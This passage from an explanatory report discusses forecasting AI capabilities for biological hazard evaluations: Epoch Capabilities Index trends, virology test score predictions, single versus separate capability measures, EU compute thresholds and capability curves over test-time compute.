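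It is unclear whether this means progress has sped up again. Epoch had changed its scoring method in the meantime, which moved scores by about one point on average, so Fable 5.2 could fall just inside the range or just outside it. Reported scores can also vary. GPT-6 Astra's is 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but 169 according to Bogaart and colleagues. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had each scored about two points below the trend. Bogaart and colleagues describe Fable 5.2's score as notable but only one data point.

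A forecasting method that works well on the ECI may not work as well in biology. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to earlier results and checking how well it predicted later ones. Separate straight lines for reasoning and conventional models predicted best on three of the four measures. These were the ECI, the length of software task that models can complete (as measured by the research organisation METR), and an index of mathematics benchmarks. All three draw heavily on mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning particularly well.

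The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone unnoticed. WeirdML also gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and laboratory biology similarly limits attempts. Epoch AI points out that developers expanded reinforcement learning and test-time compute over the same few months, so the change in trend doesn't isolate the effect of either.

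Forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

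| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, score on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters, length of task that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters, combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
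| Most forecasters, share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Forecasts of economic effects were more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

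Todd gives two reasons for the errors in his own forecasts. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also thought about scores in percentage points. He now argues that a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%. The two are roughly equal when measured as changes in log-odds (0.71 and 0.81), while a rise from 10% to 12% is much smaller (0.20).

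Both mistakes are easy to make with hazard-related tests, where early scores are often low. Forecasts of biological capability are not necessarily too slow as well, because the worst misses were in subjects where reinforcement learning works best. Forecasts about work, which is harder to check automatically, were more accurate.

### A virology forecast in hindsight

Predictions about biological capability are often too vague to score. Esvelt's suggestion that future models may help less expert users is reasonable, but it has no date or probability. A scorable forecast would name a test, a model or date, the testing conditions and a range of results.

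Such a forecast can be reconstructed for the Virology Capabilities Test. In April 2026, a forecaster would have had SecureBio's scores for o3 (43.8%) and GPT-5.5 (52.0%), and the models' ECI scores of 147.1 and 158.7. A straight line through those two points, with the virology score in log-odds, predicts how later models should do given their place on the index:

| Model | ECI | Predicted virology score | Actual virology score |
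|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161 | 54% | about 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 59% | about 58% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 174 | 63% | about 61% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's ECI score is approximate. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, puts the model at the top of the index with Claude Fable 5.2.

The predictions are surprisingly accurate for a line through two points, and luck must have helped, because a score on a 322-question test has a margin of error of about five points. All three later models also come from OpenAI. The line is less accurate when extended backwards, predicting 41% for o1, which scored 35%, and 37% for GPT-4.5, which scored 28%.

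A forecaster in April wouldn't have known the later ECI scores either. Putting Epoch's trend value for mid-November (168) into the same line gives 59%, close to the 61% that GPT-6.2 Astra achieved. Extending the two virology scores through time, without the index, gives 57%. The index therefore gave a slightly better forecast than time alone, but three models are too few to show that it always does.

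The ECI predicts performance on tests of rare knowledge less well. GPT-5.2 Pro has a lower ECI score than GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 but beat both on World Class Bio, and refusals probably don't explain the whole margin. GPT-6.2 Astra has a higher ECI score than GPT-6 Astra but scored lower on World Class Bio.

### One index or separate measures

If every skill rose and fell together, a single index would predict hazard-related scores as well as any combination of measures. Benchmark scores do largely move together. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

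Several researchers have looked for a smaller number of abilities that could explain the benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. This first component captured about half of the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so it looks like general capability.

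The second was barely distinguishable from noise. It separated models that do well at using computers and other long tasks but badly at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. GPT-5 scored lowest on it and five versions of Claude scored highest, which is why it was called "Claudiness".

Other analyses disagree about the number of abilities. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, examined 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks and found that scores tended strongly to rise together. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023. Ilić found a single general factor, while Burnell and colleagues found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

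These results provide little evidence about whether recall and reasoning are separate, because an analysis can't find a recall factor in data that hardly measure recall. The 12 benchmarks with most of the weight in Epoch's general component test science, mathematics, programming, puzzles and games, and none of them is a closed-book test of facts.

Pooling models from different years also makes skills look more closely related than they are. Newer models beat older ones on almost everything, so even two unrelated skills would show a strong correlation across several years of models. Epoch AI gives this as a reason for caution about its own figures. The shared trend is useful for predicting roughly when models will reach a given score, but less useful for comparing two models from the same month.

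Two models can change places from one test to another, which is a direct sign that one number isn't enough. On the ECI, gpt-oss-120b scores 141 and Llama 3.1 405B scores 129, but Llama did better on the Omniscience Index, which rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones. Scores also differ between fields where models reason a lot. According to Lee, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on a mathematics version of the ECI but 164 on a software version, and six points is about five months of progress on the main trend.

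Separate measures are also needed because, in a general index, a high score in one area makes up for a low score in another. In the two-input forecast, a missing fact limits the chance of success, and better reasoning doesn't raise that limit. Two models with the same index score could therefore have very different chances of completing a hazardous task.

How common such differences will be depends on why scores rise together. In what Epoch AI calls a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on all tasks, so any general improvement also improves performance in biology. In a "contingent" world, developers work on each skill separately, and scores rise together only because customers want all of them. In that case, a company that trained a model heavily on biology, perhaps for drug discovery, could raise the model's hazardous capability well beyond what its index score suggests.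 Epoch takes the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world.

Nobody has published a direct comparison of forecasts based on ECI with forecasts based on separate measures of knowledge and reasoning. Researchers would need dozens of models with an ECI score, a closed-book biology score, a score on reasoning with all the facts supplied, and a score on a test such as virology troubleshooting. Using only the older models, they would fit one forecast of the last score from ECI and another from the biology and reasoning scores, then see which made smaller errors on the newer models. The second forecast might still be less accurate, because its two inputs would be closely correlated, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate from a small sample.

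Even an accurate forecast of test scores may be a poor guide to performance on practical work. Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Rules based on training compute

Some rules use training compute as a stand-in for capability. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks.

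Reasoning training can greatly increase capability while adding little to the total number of training operations. Suppose a developer trains a conventional model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold of 10²⁵. Reasoning training adds 20%, the most that Epoch AI thought likely for the early reasoning models, which brings the total to 9.6 × 10²⁴, still under the threshold. With a compute-equivalent gain of ten, Epoch's central estimate, the model would match a conventional one trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, eight times the threshold.

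The gain in closed-book recall may be much smaller. A training-compute threshold is better suited to tracking knowledge than reasoning, because compute rises with model size and the amount of training text, both of which affect how many facts a model can store.

The threshold also doesn't count test-time compute, because users use it after training. Epoch estimates that longer thinking accounts for a factor of about three in the tenfold gain. Long after the regulator has classified a model, a user can increase its capability further by paying for more attempts or connecting it to better tools, neither of which changes the training total.

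Supporters of compute thresholds can reasonably reply that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, while capability tests need a finished model and can miss some capabilities. A threshold also spares small developers the cost of testing. It works best for choosing which models to examine first, and the AI Act doesn't rely on it alone, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. The gap would also narrow if reasoning training grew to use about as much compute as pre-training, because that compute would count towards the total.

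But a lower threshold wouldn't solve the problem. Regulators would have to set it at about 10²⁴ operations to catch every model that a tenfold gain could lift past the current threshold. That would bring in many weaker models and still wouldn't account for the compute users later use to run them.

### Capability as a curve

McFadyen and colleagues propose that evaluators report capability as a curve over test-time compute instead of one score at one budget. They also want evaluators to state each test's rules, such as how many answers a model may submit, and to compare generations of models over the same wide range of budgets. Otherwise, a test with a small fixed budget may increasingly understate what newer models can do.

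Both ends of the curve matter for forecasting misuse, because they show what a well-funded group could achieve with high spending and what someone with little money could achieve with low spending. A forecast that a model can complete a task is of little use unless it includes a budget.

The two-input forecast suggests what such a curve might look like. Suppose a user can try the five-fact, ten-step task several times and can tell when it has worked. The model makes fresh mistakes on each try, but a fact it lacks stays missing. After *m* tries, the chance of success is

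$$P_m = a^k\left[1-(1-r^n)^m\right].$$

With *a* at 0.90, this gives:

| Tries | *r* = 0.90 | *r* = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 48% |
| 2 | 34% | 57% |
| 5 | 52% | 59% |
| 10 | 58% | 59% |

On one try, the better reasoner is more than twice as likely to succeed. After ten tries the two are almost equally likely to have succeeded, because both are then limited by missing facts. A single-attempt test would therefore exaggerate the difference between these models for a user willing to retry, and would badly understate what the weaker one can do.

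If real curves had this shape, the level where they flattened would be an estimate of the knowledge ceiling. Evaluators could check this by rerunning the test with the relevant documents supplied. If the curve then rose to a higher level, missing knowledge had been the limit. If it didn't, the cause might be a step the model always gets wrong, or the test itself. McFadyen and colleagues warn that limits on the number of turns, timeouts and poor handling of long conversations can flatten a curve too early.

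The table assumes that the user recognises success, but someone following a biological procedure may not learn for weeks whether it has worked, and each attempt uses up materials. Hazard evaluations would therefore need at least two curves, one with feedback on whether each attempt succeeded and one without. They would also need to be repeated after release, because as the price per token falls, every user can afford to go further along the curve with the same model.
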